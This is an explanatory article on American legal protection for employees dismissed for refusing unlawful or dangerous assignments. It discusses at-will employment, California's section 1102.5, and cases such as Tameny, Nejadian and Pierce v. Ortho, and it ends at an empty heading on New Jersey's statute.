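# Legal protection for employees who refuse unlawful or dangerous assignments

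## Why can an employer normally dismiss someone for refusing an assignment?

In American law, an employer may normally dismiss an employee who refuses an assignment, even if the employee had good reasons. This power comes from at-will employment, the default rule that either side may end the employment at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. An employee who refuses has a right to keep the job only if an exception applies, whether from a contract term, a judge-made doctrine, or a statute. The many exceptions fit together poorly. Some depend on the industry, some depend on whether the order was actually illegal, and some protect an employee who complains about an order but not one who refuses to carry it out.

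### At-will employment

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, either party may by default end an employment of no fixed length by giving notice to the other, under Section 2922 of the California Labor Code (2024). In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an at-will employer needs no cause and no procedure beyond that notice. John Guz had worked at Bechtel, an engineering company, for more than twenty years, with steady raises and generally good reviews, when the company closed his unit and let him go. He argued that this record amounted to an unspoken promise to dismiss him only for good cause. The court disagreed, holding that raises and promotions reward past service and do not guarantee future work. It also held that the duty of good faith that the law reads into every contract did not help him, because that duty governs the terms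 the parties agreed on and cannot add new ones.

An employer and employee can agree to limit dismissal to cases of "good cause", meaning a fair and honest reason rather than a trivial or pretextual one. A company's written personnel policies can sometimes create a similar limit without a signed contract. In a job with good-cause protection, whether the employer could lawfully dismiss someone for refusing an order would depend on whether the refusal was justified.

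Outside the United States, employers ordinarily need a reason to dismiss someone. In Germany, for example, an employer with more than ten staff must be able to justify dismissing anyone who has worked there for over six months. Refusing an order can justify dismissal, but a court can examine whether the employee had to obey. Under at-will employment in the United States, courts usually don't examine this because the employer doesn't need a reason.

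### The duty to follow instructions

*Power in the employment relationship*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stronger rights for workers, describes at-will employment as work under another party's authority, for pay, for as long as both wish it to continue. The authority is as much a part of the bargain as the pay. Section 2856 of the California Labor Code (2025), which dates from 1937, obliges employees to comply substantially with all directions about their work, except where obedience is impossible or unlawful or would impose "new and unreasonable burdens". These exceptions lift the duty to obey. Protection from dismissal has to come from another rule, because section 2856 doesn't mention dismissal and section 2922 lets an employer dismiss someone who has breached no duty.

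Insubordination here means refusing, without justification, to follow a lawful and reasonable order. An at-will employer does not have to prove insubordination to dismiss someone. Whether a refusal counts as insubordination matters in jobs with good-cause protection, in lawsuits where the employer gives it as the lawful reason for a dismissal, and in claims for unemployment benefits, which the state denies to people dismissed for misconduct.

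Unemployment benefits cases contain some of the most detailed reasoning about when a refusal is justified. *Misconduct MC 255*, a guide from California's Employment Development Department, describes a man in a paint shop who refused five requests to dust the fire extinguishers in his area because he thought the task belonged to another job classification. The appeals board denied him benefits and added that employees who doubt an order should seek redress by some means other than disobedience. That advice is sensible for a task like dusting, but it works less well where the harm from obeying cannot be undone.

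The guide does accept a refusal from an employee who reasonably and in good faith believes that complying would break the law, provided the employee objects to the employer or makes a reasonable effort to. The belief can be mistaken, as long as a reasonable person in the same position could have held it. In one case, an employer told a supervisor to fire a worker at once and ask no questions. The supervisor refused because she suspected that the real reason was the worker's union membership, which would have made the dismissal illegal. Her only evidence was that the employer had said when he hired her that he wanted no union in the plant, and she never raised the objection with him. Her refusal therefore failed the test, and the state treated her own dismissal as a dismissal for misconduct.

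Nelly Amador, a laboratory technician who prepared tissue for pathologists at a county hospital, refused to select and cut samples from specimens that doctors had removed from living patients. A diagnosis could depend on the cut, and she thought a physician or specially trained technician should make it. Two hospitals where she had worked before did not let technicians do this, and three outside pathologists agreed with her. Her employer dismissed her for incompetence and insubordination. In *Amador v. Unemployment Ins. Appeals Bd.* (1984), a majority of the California Supreme Court held that a worker does not commit misconduct by refusing work out of a reasonable, good-faith fear for the health of others, and that Amador met this standard.

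Amador won unemployment benefits, but the ruling did not give her the job back. The court said explicitly that conduct can justify a dismissal without disqualifying the worker from benefits. The distinction is even clearer in the California Supreme Court's *Paratransit, Inc. v. Unemployment Ins. Appeals Bd.* (2014), where a driver refused to sign a disciplinary notice because he believed that signing would admit guilt. The court found that he had made a good-faith error at most and allowed him benefits, but nobody in the case disputed his employer's right to fire him. The generous language in these decisions is about whether a dismissed worker can collect benefits.

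### Refusing, reporting and resigning

Refusal means declining to carry out an assignment while staying in the job. Disclosure, also called reporting or whistleblowing, means telling a manager, an authority or the public about a violation or a danger. The law can treat the two differently, although the same employee often does both within minutes.

California's main whistleblower statute, Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code (2024), forbids retaliation for disclosing a violation of the law or refusing to take part in one. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer imposes because an employee did something the law protects. Subdivision (b) covers an employee who discloses information with "reasonable cause to believe" that it reveals a violation. Subdivision (c) covers an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation, but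 does not mention reasonable cause.

In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), the California Court of Appeal held that an employee who refuses an assignment must show that the activity would actually have broken a specific statute, rule or regulation, which a judge decides as a question of law. A reasonable belief is enough only for an employee who discloses a suspected violation. Patrick Nejadian supervised septic-system approvals for Los Angeles County. After a wildfire, his superiors wanted to let homeowners rebuild on their existing systems, and he declined to approve some requests because he believed they broke the code. A jury awarded him almost $300,000 on his refusal claim and a related one, but the court reversed the whole award. He had mostly testified about "the Code" without naming a provision, and the plumbing code allowed exceptions for buildings destroyed by fire.

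A reasonable mistake about the law does not defeat a claim for disclosure, though under *Nejadian* it would defeat a claim for refusal. In *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, decided in December 2025, an employee had accused his company of violating the Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues for similar work. He was wrong about the law, since the act covers only pay gaps based on gender, race or ethnicity. The trial judge threw out the jury's verdict in his favor for that reason, but the appeal court reversed the trial judge (Ettinger, 2025, *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*).

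Other states have different rules. Minnesota's statute requires good faith from an employee who reports a suspected violation, but one who refuses an order must have "an objective basis in fact" for believing it unlawful and must tell the employer so. The test for refusal is stricter, but it does not require an actual violation. Louisiana's environmental statute protects an employee who "discloses" a practice and does not mention refusal, but in *Kirk Menard v. Targa Resources, L.L.C.*, decided in June 2023, the Louisiana Supreme Court held that refusing is itself a way of disclosing. Menard, a safety specialist at a gas company's plant, said that a manager had told him to dilute sewage samples with bottled water so that they would meet regulatory limits. He answered, "no, we're going to correct it the right way", and reported the request to his supervisor. The company dismissed him six days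 later. The judges reasoned that it would be absurd to protect employees only after they had done the damage and then reported it.

Lawmakers have real reasons to hesitate over protecting refusal, even though the Louisiana judges have the stronger argument about incentives. An employee who refuses a task withholds work that the employer is paying for. An employee who reports a problem can keep working in the meantime, whereas a refused task stays undone or falls to a colleague. Amador's hospital tolerated her refusal for nearly two years, until the other technician complained about having to do all the cutting.

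A manager also learns of a refusal immediately, whereas a report can reach a regulator before the manager hears of it, if the manager ever does. This helps the employee a little in any later lawsuit, because the employer can hardly deny having known of the refusal, but it also gives the employer an immediate reason for dismissal, which it can call insubordination.

The hardest part of refusing an assignment is having to decide alone whether it is unlawful, before any court or agency has looked at the facts and sometimes against the advice of the company's own lawyers. An employee who reports a suspected violation can leave that decision to people with the power to investigate. Nejadian's dispute began in 2010, and his director testified that the county's lawyers had reviewed the rebuilding policy. Nejadian did not learn until 2019 that he had failed to prove a violation.

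An employee who resigns avoids a dispute over whether to obey, but loses the salary. Resigning also usually weakens any legal claim, because an employee who leaves voluntarily has not been dismissed. Courts make an exception, called constructive discharge, where the employer in effect forced the resignation. In *Amador* the California Supreme Court described refusing an assignment as a "less drastic step" than resigning, and reasoned that whatever justifies quitting should also justify refusing. That reasoning applies to unemployment benefits, but nothing in at-will employment extends it to keeping the job.

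### Three kinds of assignment

How much protection an employee gets for refusing an order depends heavily on what was wrong with it. Employees have the strongest case when the assignment is unlawful, such as diluting a sewage sample to get it past the regulator, because a legislature or agency has already condemned the act and the employer has no legitimate interest in having it done. The difficulty is proving that the law prohibited it.

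Other assignments are dangerous to the worker, whether or not they break a rule. The California EDD guide cites a 1985 case in which employees refused to enter an area where they feared exposure to radiation, and the court found their fear reasonable. Federal workplace-safety law protects some refusals of this kind. *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), lists the conditions, including that the worker reasonably fears death or serious injury and has no time to get an inspection.

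The third kind of assignment is lawful but dangerous to others. Amador's is close to a pure example, because the judges decided her case on the risk to patients, not the legality of the order. An engineer who believes that a product will hurt its users, in a field where no law yet sets a standard, is in much the same position. Neither general rules about illegal orders nor rules about the worker's own safety cover such a refusal. Any protection tends to be specific to an industry. Truck drivers and seamen, for example, may under certain conditions refuse work that they reasonably fear would seriously injure members of the public.

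One order can fall under more than one of these headings. Driving a truck with failing brakes, for example, may violate a federal rule and endanger the driver and everyone else on the road. The driver's lawyer will usually look for the violated rule first.

### Routes to a remedy

A dismissed employee can sue for wrongful discharge, a claim that judges created without a statute. The California Supreme Court recognized it in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), and the court's decision in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998) describes it as a narrow exception to at-will employment that most other states also have. The employee can recover damages if the dismissal offended a fundamental public policy, for example because the employee was dismissed for refusing to violate a statute. The *Restatement of Employment Law*, an influential summary of judge-made rules that does not bind any court,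 would go further than *Nejadian* did under the California statute. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, its section 5.02 covers an employee who refuses an act that he or she "reasonably and in good faith believes" to be unlawful. In *Public Policy and Workers' Rights*, McGinley and Porter (2017) criticize the drafters for dropping protection against discipline short of dismissal, which leaves an employee who is demoted or suspended without a claim. They also object to the requirement that the employee's belief be reasonable.

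A claim under a statute often covers more employer conduct or offers more remedies. Minnesota's law bars employers from disciplining, threatening or penalizing a protected employee, as well as dismissing one. A Californian who wins a claim under section 1102.5 can receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation in addition to other remedies, and the judge may order the employer to pay the employee's legal fees. A workplace notice from CSUSB, a state university in San Bernardino, lists reinstatement among the possible consequences for the employer. Louisiana's environmental statute provides for triple damages. The newer AI laws, including California's SB 53, are statutes of this general type.

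Employees who believe their employer has retaliated against them can also complain to OSHA, which investigates complaints under more than twenty whistleblower laws. These laws differ on whether they protect a refusal to work. The trucking law, for example, protects a driver who refuses to operate an unsafe vehicle only if the driver first asked the employer to fix it and the employer did not.

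## When can an employee sue after being dismissed for refusing to break the law?

In most American states, employees dismissed for refusing to break the law can sue their employer for wrongful discharge, a claim also called the public-policy exception to at-will employment. California's courts accepted the claim early and later narrowed it, mainly by requiring that the public policy be based on enacted law.

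### From perjury to price fixing

In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980), the Supreme Court of California traced the exception back to *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959). Petermann, a business agent for the Teamsters union, alleged that the union had told him to give false testimony under oath to a legislative committee. He testified truthfully, and the union dismissed him. No statute forbade a dismissal on those grounds, but a California appeals court let him sue. The court reasoned that letting an employer make someone's job depend on committing perjury would encourage both of them to commit crimes.

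Gordon Tameny, who had worked for the oil company Arco for 15 years, managed its relations with independent service stations around Bakersfield. According to his complaint, Arco pressed him in the early 1970s to "threaten [and] cajole" the station owners into cutting gasoline prices to a level the company had chosen. That would have violated federal and state antitrust law and a court order that already bound Arco. Tameny refused, and Arco dismissed him in March 1975. Arco recorded the reasons as "incompetence" and "unsatisfactory performance". The case reached the state supreme court before a trial had settled which account was true, and the court had to assume that Tameny's allegations were correct.

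Arco conceded that an employee could sue over a dismissal for refusing to commit a crime. The parties disputed whether the employee could sue only for breach of contract or also in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongful harm such as negligence and fraud. Employees who sue for breach of contract recover what the employer's promise was worth, which may be little if the employer could have ended the job at any time. A tort claim also lets them seek compensation for emotional distress, and punitive damages if the employer behaved especially badly. Petermann had asked only for back wages, so the court in his case did not have to decide whether employees could sue in tort.

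Five of the seven justices held that Tameny could sue in tort. They relied partly on an 1896 case in which a railroad had wrongly put a passenger off a train before her stop. The railroad wanted to pay only for her second ticket and lost time, but the court let her claim for the whole injury because the railroad had breached a duty that the law attached to the contract. Similarly, an employer's duty not to dismiss someone for refusing to commit a crime comes from the criminal law and binds every employer, whatever the contract says.

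Justice Manuel agreed with the result but thought the court should have based it on section 2856 of the Labor Code, which excuses employees from obeying unlawful directions, rather than on "vague and ill-defined" public policy. Justice Clark dissented, arguing that the legislature had declared the state's policy when it enacted the at-will rule and had added a few exceptions, such as one for employees who serve as election officers. He thought judges should not add another. He read *Petermann* as allowing contract damages at most, and argued that if Arco had broken antitrust law, someone could bring a separate case about that.

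Clark was right that the at-will statute contains no exception for public policy. But a separate antitrust case would have done little for Tameny, who had already lost an antitrust claim for triple damages in the lower courts and did not pursue it further. The legislature has not abolished the tort in the decades since, and in 2003 it added a protection for refusals to the Labor Code. *Tameny* and the principle it took from *Petermann* remain good law. The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025), cites *Tameny* as authority and uses a refusal to fix prices as its model example.

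### Which laws count as public policy

Perjury and price fixing are crimes, so the judges in those cases readily found a public policy against them. Later courts had to decide what else public policy covered. In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), Daniel Foley had told his company's management that his new supervisor was under investigation for embezzling from a previous employer. The company later dismissed him. The court rejected his tort claim because the information served the company's interests rather than the public's.

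The California Supreme Court repeated the reasoning from *Foley* ten years later in *Green v. Ralee Engineering*. A useful check is whether the employer and the employee could lawfully have agreed to the opposite. A contract that obliged an employee to fix prices would be void, but a company can agree with its staff that they need not pass on what they learn about a colleague's past, so dismissing someone for passing it on breaches no duty to the public. The court likewise held in *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994) that the tort does not exist to enforce a company's internal operating practices or its union agreements, both of which the employee had complained the company was violating.

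The Supreme Court of California set the most important limit in *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992). Vincent Gantt managed an insurance company's sales office. A colleague told him that another manager was sexually harassing her, and he reported it to his superiors several times. When a state agency investigated, Gantt felt that the company's lawyer was pressing him to take back his statement that he had reported the complaints, but he gave the investigator his account anyway. Less than two months later, the company demoted him, and he soon left for another job. A jury found that the company had forced him out for refusing to lie or withhold testimony, and it awarded him $1.34 million on all his claims.

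Gantt would have won under almost any version of the rule, because his case closely resembled Petermann's and obstructing the agency's investigation was a crime. But the court also answered a broader question it had asked the parties to address, ruling that a public policy must have a basis in a constitution or a statute. The majority feared that judges would otherwise mistake their own preferences for the policy of the state. Employers can also fairly be expected to know what constitutions and statutes require, so a rule with this limit does not surprise a law-abiding employer.

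Justice Kennard agreed that Gantt should win but objected that his case did not raise the broader question of which sources can establish public policy. She also thought the majority's answer was wrong, because courts had long found public policy in earlier judicial decisions, executive orders, regulations and rules of professional conduct. New Jersey's supreme court had accepted in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980) that a professional code of ethics can sometimes be enough. In California, an engineer who refuses an order because it violates a professional code also needs a statute that supports the code's rule.

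*Green* relaxed the limit to allow claims based on some regulations. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts for a Boeing supplier. He complained to his managers and the company president that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. When the company closed its night shift in 1991, it dismissed him but kept some inspectors with less experience. He could not point to a statute that specifically prohibited the shipments, but federal aviation regulations required manufacturers to maintain inspection systems. The court held that a regulation can supply the public policy if it is authorized by a statute and carries out an important purpose of that statute, in this case the safety of air passengers.

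The company argued that employers could not be expected to know the fine details of administrative regulations. The majority answered that no reasonable parts manufacturer could read the regulations in this case and think it was free to supply defective parts. That answer is convincing for aircraft parts but less so for an obscure technical requirement, which may be why the court still required the policy to be fundamental.

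The same principle covers refusals, although Green had reported a problem rather than refused an order. The court relied partly on an Oregon case in which an airline had dismissed a maintenance worker for refusing to install a defective part. California's appeals court applied the principle to a refusal in *Scott v. Phoenix Schools* (2009), after a preschool dismissed its director for declining to enroll a child whose enrollment would have broken the state's staffing rules.

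### What the employee must prove

Under the 2025 jury instruction, an employee who sues for wrongful discharge in California has to prove five things:

1. The defendant was the employer. An employee cannot bring this claim against the individual manager who gave the order.
2. The employer dismissed the employee. A forced resignation can count, but a decision not to renew a contract that is about to expire does not.
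3. The refusal was a "substantial motivating reason" for the dismissal. It need not have been the only reason.
4. The employee suffered harm.
5. The dismissal was a substantial factor in causing that harm.

Before the jury considers these, the judge decides whether a dismissal for the alleged reason would violate public policy. In *Stevenson v. Superior Court* (1997), the state supreme court set out four conditions the policy must meet. It must rest on a constitution or statute, which since *Green* includes some regulations. It must benefit the public, not only the individual. It must have existed at the time of the dismissal, so a law that takes effect a month later does not count. And it must be "fundamental" and "substantial", which excludes many laws that only regulate dealings between private parties.

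The claim is also subject to the limits of the law the employee relies on. California's ban on age discrimination, for example, applies only to employers with at least five employees. In *Jennings v. Marralle* (1994), the court held that an employee of a smaller business could not use the tort to avoid that requirement. Similarly, if a legislature writes a new safety law with narrow definitions, an employee outside those definitions may also be unable to sue in tort.

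*Foley*, *Gantt* and *Green* still govern these questions. The Judicial Council of California notes that *Green* overruled *Gantt* on a separate point, but it continues to cite *Gantt* on the judge's role and the kinds of dismissal that violate public policy.

### Refusing and reporting under section 1102.5

Employees can also sue under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Subdivision (c) applies if they refused to take part in a violation of the law, and subdivision (b) applies if they disclosed one. Neither subdivision requires the violated law to express a fundamental public policy, so a violation of a minor local regulation is enough. Both cover demotion and other serious harm at work as well as dismissal.

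Under *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), the case about septic systems after a wildfire, only an employee who refused has to show an actual violation. The California Court of Appeal said the employee must first identify a specific activity and a specific statute, rule or regulation. The judge must then decide whether the activity would violate that law before a jury decides whether the employee refused and whether the refusal contributed to the punishment.

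Patrick Nejadian failed at the first two steps. One of the two approvals he described in any detail was for a new spa at a house in Altadena. The rules required room for a backup drainage system, but he had no evidence that the spa would take up that room, and the contractor had written that it would not. The court also required Nejadian to show that the exception for buildings destroyed by fire did not apply. His lawyer argued that the other approval violated the county's own rebuilding guidelines, but the court answered that guidelines are not statutes, rules or regulations.

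An employee deciding whether to obey an order will rarely be able to do this analysis. Even Nejadian, a senior specialist who had rewritten the county's manual on septic systems, could not prove that the approvals were illegal. The court's reading follows the wording of the two subdivisions, but it means that an employee who refuses takes the risk of every exception and ambiguity in the law, including those that the employer's lawyers find later.

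An intermediate court decided *Nejadian*, so the state supreme court could still read the statute differently. For now, other authorities follow it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2025) directs judges to decide whether the refused activity was unlawful and to tell the jury the answer. The accompanying verdict form, *CACI No. VF-4602. Whistleblower Protection*, includes a question about reasonable cause but notes that courts should omit it in refusal cases.

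The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Nejadian* in *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC* (2022). Aaron Killgore worked for a consulting firm that was preparing an environmental assessment of helicopter landing sites for the US Army Reserve. His team learned that helicopters had been training at the site for more than a decade, with almost no record of the effects. The Army's project leader told the team to leave the earlier flights out of the report and not to discuss them in emails. Killgore told her that the omission would violate federal environmental law. He also raised its legality with his own supervisor, who told him to do what the client asked. The firm dismissed him in June 2017, hours after the project leader complained about him at a meeting.

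The court allowed Killgore's reporting claim to go to trial, along with his wrongful discharge claim, which depended on it. A jury could find his belief reasonable because two colleagues had also thought the earlier flights belonged in the report, and one had called leaving them out "unethical and probably illegal". His refusal claim failed because he had never refused. He had kept working on the report until his last day, and he testified that the firm dismissed him before he had the chance to refuse.

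Subdivision (b) of the statute also protects employees before they report a violation, because it forbids an employer to retaliate based on a belief that an employee "may disclose" one. Subdivision (c) has no similar wording for an employee who may refuse. An employee who objects to an order but keeps working while the company considers the objection, as a cautious lawyer might advise, is therefore not yet protected for refusing.

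### What a mistake costs

An employee who reports a suspected violation can be mistaken about the law and still have a claim. Manuel Contreras was wrong about the Equal Pay Act, but his mistake did not defeat his reporting claim. He was a sanitation worker with a tenth-grade education, and the jury had awarded him more than $182,000, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the court held that the jury, not the judge, decides whether such a belief was reasonable. In a refusal case, the judge's ruling on the law does not depend on the employee's education or the advice the employee received.

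Protection for reporting also has limits. Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* notes that an employee cannot rely on a law that does not exist. A judge can also end a case before trial if no reasonable person could have shared the employee's belief. In *Veto v. the Boeing Company*, an unpublished February 2026 decision, the Ninth Circuit upheld a pretrial ruling for Boeing on a reporting claim. An employee who merely thinks a policy is unwise or wasteful has no claim.

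The most useful precaution for an employee who plans to refuse is to tell a supervisor why. Subdivision (b) has covered reports to a supervisor since 2014, and the employee does not have to name a specific law. The report may still be protected even if the refusal turns out to rest on a mistake. Nejadian had told his managers that their changes violated the county code, but his lawyer added the section 1102.5 claim midway through the trial, and the judge let the jury consider it only as a refusal claim.

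This precaution may not protect an employee who refused an order that was in fact lawful. The employer can argue that it dismissed the employee for the refusal and would have done so without the report. It must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which is a demanding standard, but in these circumstances it has a plausible case.

The effect of a mistake on a claim under the judge-made tort is less clear. *Green* allows an employee to sue over a dismissal for reporting "reasonably based suspicions", without proof of an actual violation. *Gantt* listed the usual grounds for a claim, including "refusing to violate a statute" and "reporting an alleged violation", but used the word "alleged" only for reporting. That list summarized earlier cases and did not decide how to treat mistakes, but an employee who refused would be unwise to assume that the tort excuses mistakes the statute does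 not. If the claim rests on section 1102.5(c) itself, that section's requirement of an actual violation probably applies too.

### Texas and New York

Texas protects refusals more narrowly. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), deckhand Michael Hauck said his employer had told him to pump the boat's bilges into the water. A notice on the boat said this was illegal, and the Coast Guard confirmed it when he telephoned. He refused, and the company dismissed him. The company said it had dismissed him for other reasons, including a refusal to swab the deck. The Texas Supreme Court let him sue and created an exception for employees dismissed for the "sole reason" that they refused to perform an illegal act. The act must also carry criminal penalties.

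In Texas, the refusal must be the sole reason for the dismissal, so an employee dismissed partly for refusing to commit a crime and partly for poor attendance loses. In California, the same employee could win by showing that the refusal was a substantial reason or, under section 1102.5, a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision.

Texas also reverses California's preference for employees who report violations over those who refuse to commit them. In *Winters v. Houston Chronicle* (1990), the Texas Supreme Court declined to create a similar claim for a private employee who said his employer had dismissed him for reporting suspected crimes to management. An employee dismissed for reporting a falsified record therefore needs a statute to sue, even though one dismissed for refusing to falsify it could use the judge-made rule. In *Safeshred v. Martinez* (2012), the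 court confirmed that a *Sabine Pilot* claim is a tort claim and that an employee can seek punitive damages, but it found too little evidence to award them in that case.

In *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983), New York's highest court refused to create a tort of wrongful discharge. Joseph Murphy, an assistant treasurer who had worked for the company since 1957, alleged that it dismissed him for revealing at least $50 million in illegal accounting manipulations and for refusing to take part in them. Much like Justice Clark in *Tameny*, the court reasoned that such a large change to at-will employment was a matter for the legislature, which could hear from all sides and decide who should be protected and how.

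The New York legislature passed a whistleblower statute the following year, but the court has not changed its position on the tort. In *Sullivan v. Harnisch* (2012), it rejected the claim of a hedge fund's compliance officer who said the firm had dismissed him for confronting its president about improper stock sales.

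## What if the work is lawful but the employee thinks it endangers the public?

American courts rarely protect an employee who refuses lawful work because it might hurt other people. The judge-made claim for wrongful discharge depends on an existing public policy, and an expert's honest opinion that a product is unsafe does not create one. Statutes in New Jersey and New York give broader protection, and New York's now covers some refusals where the employee does not suspect a violation of the law.

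### Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical

Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho, a drug company. In the spring of 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid medicine for diarrhea in infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that some scientists suspected of causing cancer. Ortho's European formula had a similar concentration, but the whole team agreed that the proposed formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months.

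By late March the rest of the team had decided to go ahead anyway, apparently because the marketing division wanted it. The next step was to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people. Pierce objected in a memorandum and then told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose other projects. After a meeting in June she concluded that Ortho was demoting her, and she resigned the next day.

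In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey assumed that Ortho had in effect dismissed Pierce over the drug. It held that employees can sue when a dismissal is "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy", but ruled six to one that Pierce had no case to take to trial. A mandate can come from legislation, regulations, judicial decisions and sometimes a professional code of ethics. California, by contrast, has required a basis in a constitution or statute since *Gantt*. The New Jersey test is still in use, and the state's courts publish a jury instruction for *Pierce* claims that covers employees dismissed for refusing to do something that would violate such a policy.

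Pierce lost because she could not point to a mandate that applied to her work. The oath's promise to "never do harm to anyone" was too general to forbid laboratory studies and an application to the FDA. No patient could receive the drug until the FDA allowed it. Pierce claimed only that saccharin was controversial, not that it was harmful, and her lawyer conceded that she would offer no expert evidence of danger. The court said the case would be "far different" if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on human tests.

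The majority also feared for research in general. "Chaos would result", it wrote, if a single doctor could decide by conscience whether a project should continue. Pierce was free to refuse, in the court's view, but had no right to keep her job if she did. (German courts, by contrast, have protected some refusals based on conscience.)

Justice Pashman, the lone dissenter, replied that Pierce had never claimed a power to stop the project. She had only declined to work on it herself, and Ortho had carried on by reassigning staff. This is a good answer on the facts of the case, but it would be weaker if the employee were the only person able to do the work, because a refusal could then stop the project. Even then, the fear of chaos is a much better reason for letting the employer find someone else for the task than for letting it dismiss a doctor who is willing to work on other drugs.

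Pashman also doubted that the FDA was an adequate safeguard, since it might never learn that a safer formula was possible. He was probably right, but this is a better argument for protecting disclosure than for protecting refusal, because a regulator learns nothing when a doctor quietly moves to another project. The majority's reliance on the FDA is also limited, because many products reach the public without a regulator's prior approval. An employee who refused to work on one of those products could distinguish her case from Pierce's, though she would still need a clear mandate.

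Pashman also disagreed with the majority about timing, asking whether Pierce should have waited until "the first infant was placed before her". The majority denied that harm must be imminent before an employee may refuse, but it relied heavily on the fact that nobody was at risk when Pierce stopped work. That reasoning favors employees who object late, when changing course is harder and people may already be in danger.

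His strongest objection was that the court had created a new claim and then denied Pierce the chance to prove it. He thought she could have relied on several codes governing medical experiments, including the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the American Medical Association's guidelines and the Nuremberg Code. Those codes might not have been enough for her to win. The Nuremberg Code forbids experiments when there is reason to expect death or disabling injury, which she had not alleged. The closest match was a clause in the Declaration of Helsinki that says doctors should not take part in research on human subjects unless they believe the hazards are predictable. The World Medical Association added that clause in October 1975, four months after she resigned.

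### When a professional code counts

Colorado's supreme court set the conditions for relying on a professional code in *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996). Diana Mariani, a certified public accountant at Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado, was preparing documents about a proposed merger with the Nevada and New Mexico branches. She testified that her supervisor threatened to have her fired if she could not quantify the merger's benefits. She found none, because she believed both branches were insolvent. She also objected to benefits that her supervisors had added to the documents. The company later dismissed her, citing a restructuring.

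Mariani relied on a rule of the state accountancy board that forbids accountants to "knowingly misrepresent facts" or subordinate their judgment to others. The company argued that ethical codes are too vague to give employers fair notice. The court disagreed about this rule and sent her claim back for trial, but it set limits on the use of codes generally:

- The provision must serve the public rather than the profession.
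- It must concern more than technical matters.
- It must clearly direct the professional to act, or not to act, in a particular way.
- The court must weigh the public interest behind it against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions.

The third condition excludes most general statements about safety. In *Lampe v. Presbyterian Medical Center* (1978), a Colorado hospital had dismissed a head nurse who refused to cut her staff's overtime because she thought the cut would endanger patients. She pointed to a statute that let the state discipline nurses who acted inconsistently with patients' health or safety. An appeals court held that this was too general to support a claim, and *Mariani* cited the decision with apparent approval. Unlike the accountant's rule, which specified what she must not write, the nursing statute did not specify how many hours of overtime were safe.

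The accountancy rule also carried state authority, because the legislature had created the board and authorized it to write rules of conduct and discipline accountants who broke them. A code published by a voluntary association, which members can ignore without losing a license, is weaker evidence of public policy. A state's courts may refuse to consider a code at all, even when the employee is a licensed professional. In *Horn v. New York Times* (2003), New York's highest court refused to make an exception to at-will employment for an in-house physician who relied on her ethical obligations. ALFA International's *Labor & Employment* lists this among several such refusals.

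An employee's expertise does not make up for the lack of a rule against the work. In *Geary v. United States Steel* (1974), a Pennsylvania case that the New Jersey court cited, a salesman warned his managers that a new product was defective and dangerous. He lost partly because he was not qualified to make technical judgments. Pierce was qualified but lost because other qualified people disagreed with her.

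The court in *Mariani* took a broader view of what counts as refusing. Mariani had mostly objected, and the company argued that she had never refused outright. The court said an employee can refuse by inaction, as long as the employer knew or should have known the reason. It did not decide whether an objection alone would be enough.

### Employer control and its critics

The majority in *Pierce* applied a broader view, that the person who runs a business should decide what work gets done and who does it. The legal scholar Richard Epstein gave the best-known defense of that view in *In Defense of the Contract at Will* (1984). Epstein argued that employers and employees should be free to choose the terms of employment, and that many choose at-will terms because both sides benefit. An employee can leave a bad employer without giving a reason, while an employer who dismisses good workers for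 bad reasons has to replace them and gets a poor reputation. At-will employment is also cheap to administer, because nobody has to prove in court why a job ended. Parties who want more security can bargain for it.

This argument is strong for disputes that affect only the employer and the employee, but weaker for a case like Pierce's, because the children who would take the medicine are not parties to her contract. Ortho and Pierce could both have been content with terms that left those children worse off. A defender of at-will employment can reply that regulators and injury lawsuits protect outsiders, which is close to what the majority said about drug research. But lawsuits come after the injury, and regulators depend on information that companies hold.

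Lawrence Blades had made the opposing case in *Employment at Will vs. Individual Freedom* (1967), an article that helped persuade courts to create the tort. He argued that because employees depend on their employers far more than employers depend on any one employee, employers can use the threat of dismissal to control conduct in which they have no legitimate interest. Professionals were his clearest example, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey quoted his description of an engineer whose employer threatens to dismiss him unless he falsifies data or approves a product that fails to meet minimum standards.

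The best reply to Blades is that courts cannot easily tell a principled refusal from an ordinary workplace quarrel, and that a broad right to sue would invite weak claims from people dismissed for other reasons. Blades acknowledged that risk. His examples involve falsehoods or existing standards, so the employer could hardly claim surprise. Courts have no such reference point when the dispute is over whether an untested product is safe enough. Protecting every sincere refusal would protect careless judgments along with careful ones, while deciding which side was right would require judges to settle scientific questions that experts had not. Requiring the employee's belief to be reasonable is a compromise that New Jersey and New York have adopted by statute.

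### New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act

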